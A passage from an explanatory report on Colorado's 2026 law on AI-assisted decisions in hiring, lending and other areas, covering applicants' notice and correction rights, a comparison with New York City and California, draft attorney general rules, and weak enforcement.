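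Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. According to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026. The state replaced it in May. The new law will let customers refused by a bank see the data behind the decision, and it also covers jobs, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the starting date.

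Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Changing the weights from 40% to 35% would not affect whether the software is covered. Someone who is turned down must receive a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days, without having to ask. On request, they can learn the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of data it used. They can correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

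| | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Outweighs every other criterion, decides alone or overrules | Decides without real human involvement | Affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor |
| Before the decision | Notice, with the qualities assessed | Notice, with how the software works | Notice that the employer uses it |
| After a rejection | Nothing about the individual decision | Output and how the company used it, on request | Software's role, automatically; data and tool details, on request |
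| Figures for groups | Published every year | None for the public | None for the public |

The Colorado statute does not expressly require reasons for a particular score, but the state's attorney general has to write more detailed rules. Under the August 2026 draft, an employer would be in breach if it could not give the principal reasons for an adverse output, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The draft would also bar employers from using tools whose suppliers could not provide those reasons. These rules would bring hiring closer to American credit law, which requires creditors to state their principal reasons, and would raise the same problems of choosing them.

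Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a revised draft from October still goes beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber's concern about timing is reasonable, since the final rules are due by the day the duties begin. But an employer can start finding out from its supplier why a tool rejects people without waiting for detailed rules.

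Two parts of the Colorado law bear on symbolic compliance. Complying with the law is no defence under any other law, so an employer sued for discrimination can't escape liability just by producing its notices, though a judge could still be impressed by them. The enforcement provisions look weaker. Individuals cannot sue under the law, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time post.

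Colorado's attorney general must report to the legislature each January, starting in 2028, how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation. New York City's law has no such requirement, and only a state audit revealed how little the city had found. But on 1 January 2030 Colorado's law repeals the subsection that contains both the reporting requirement and the 60-day correction period, so the legislature will receive only two reports.
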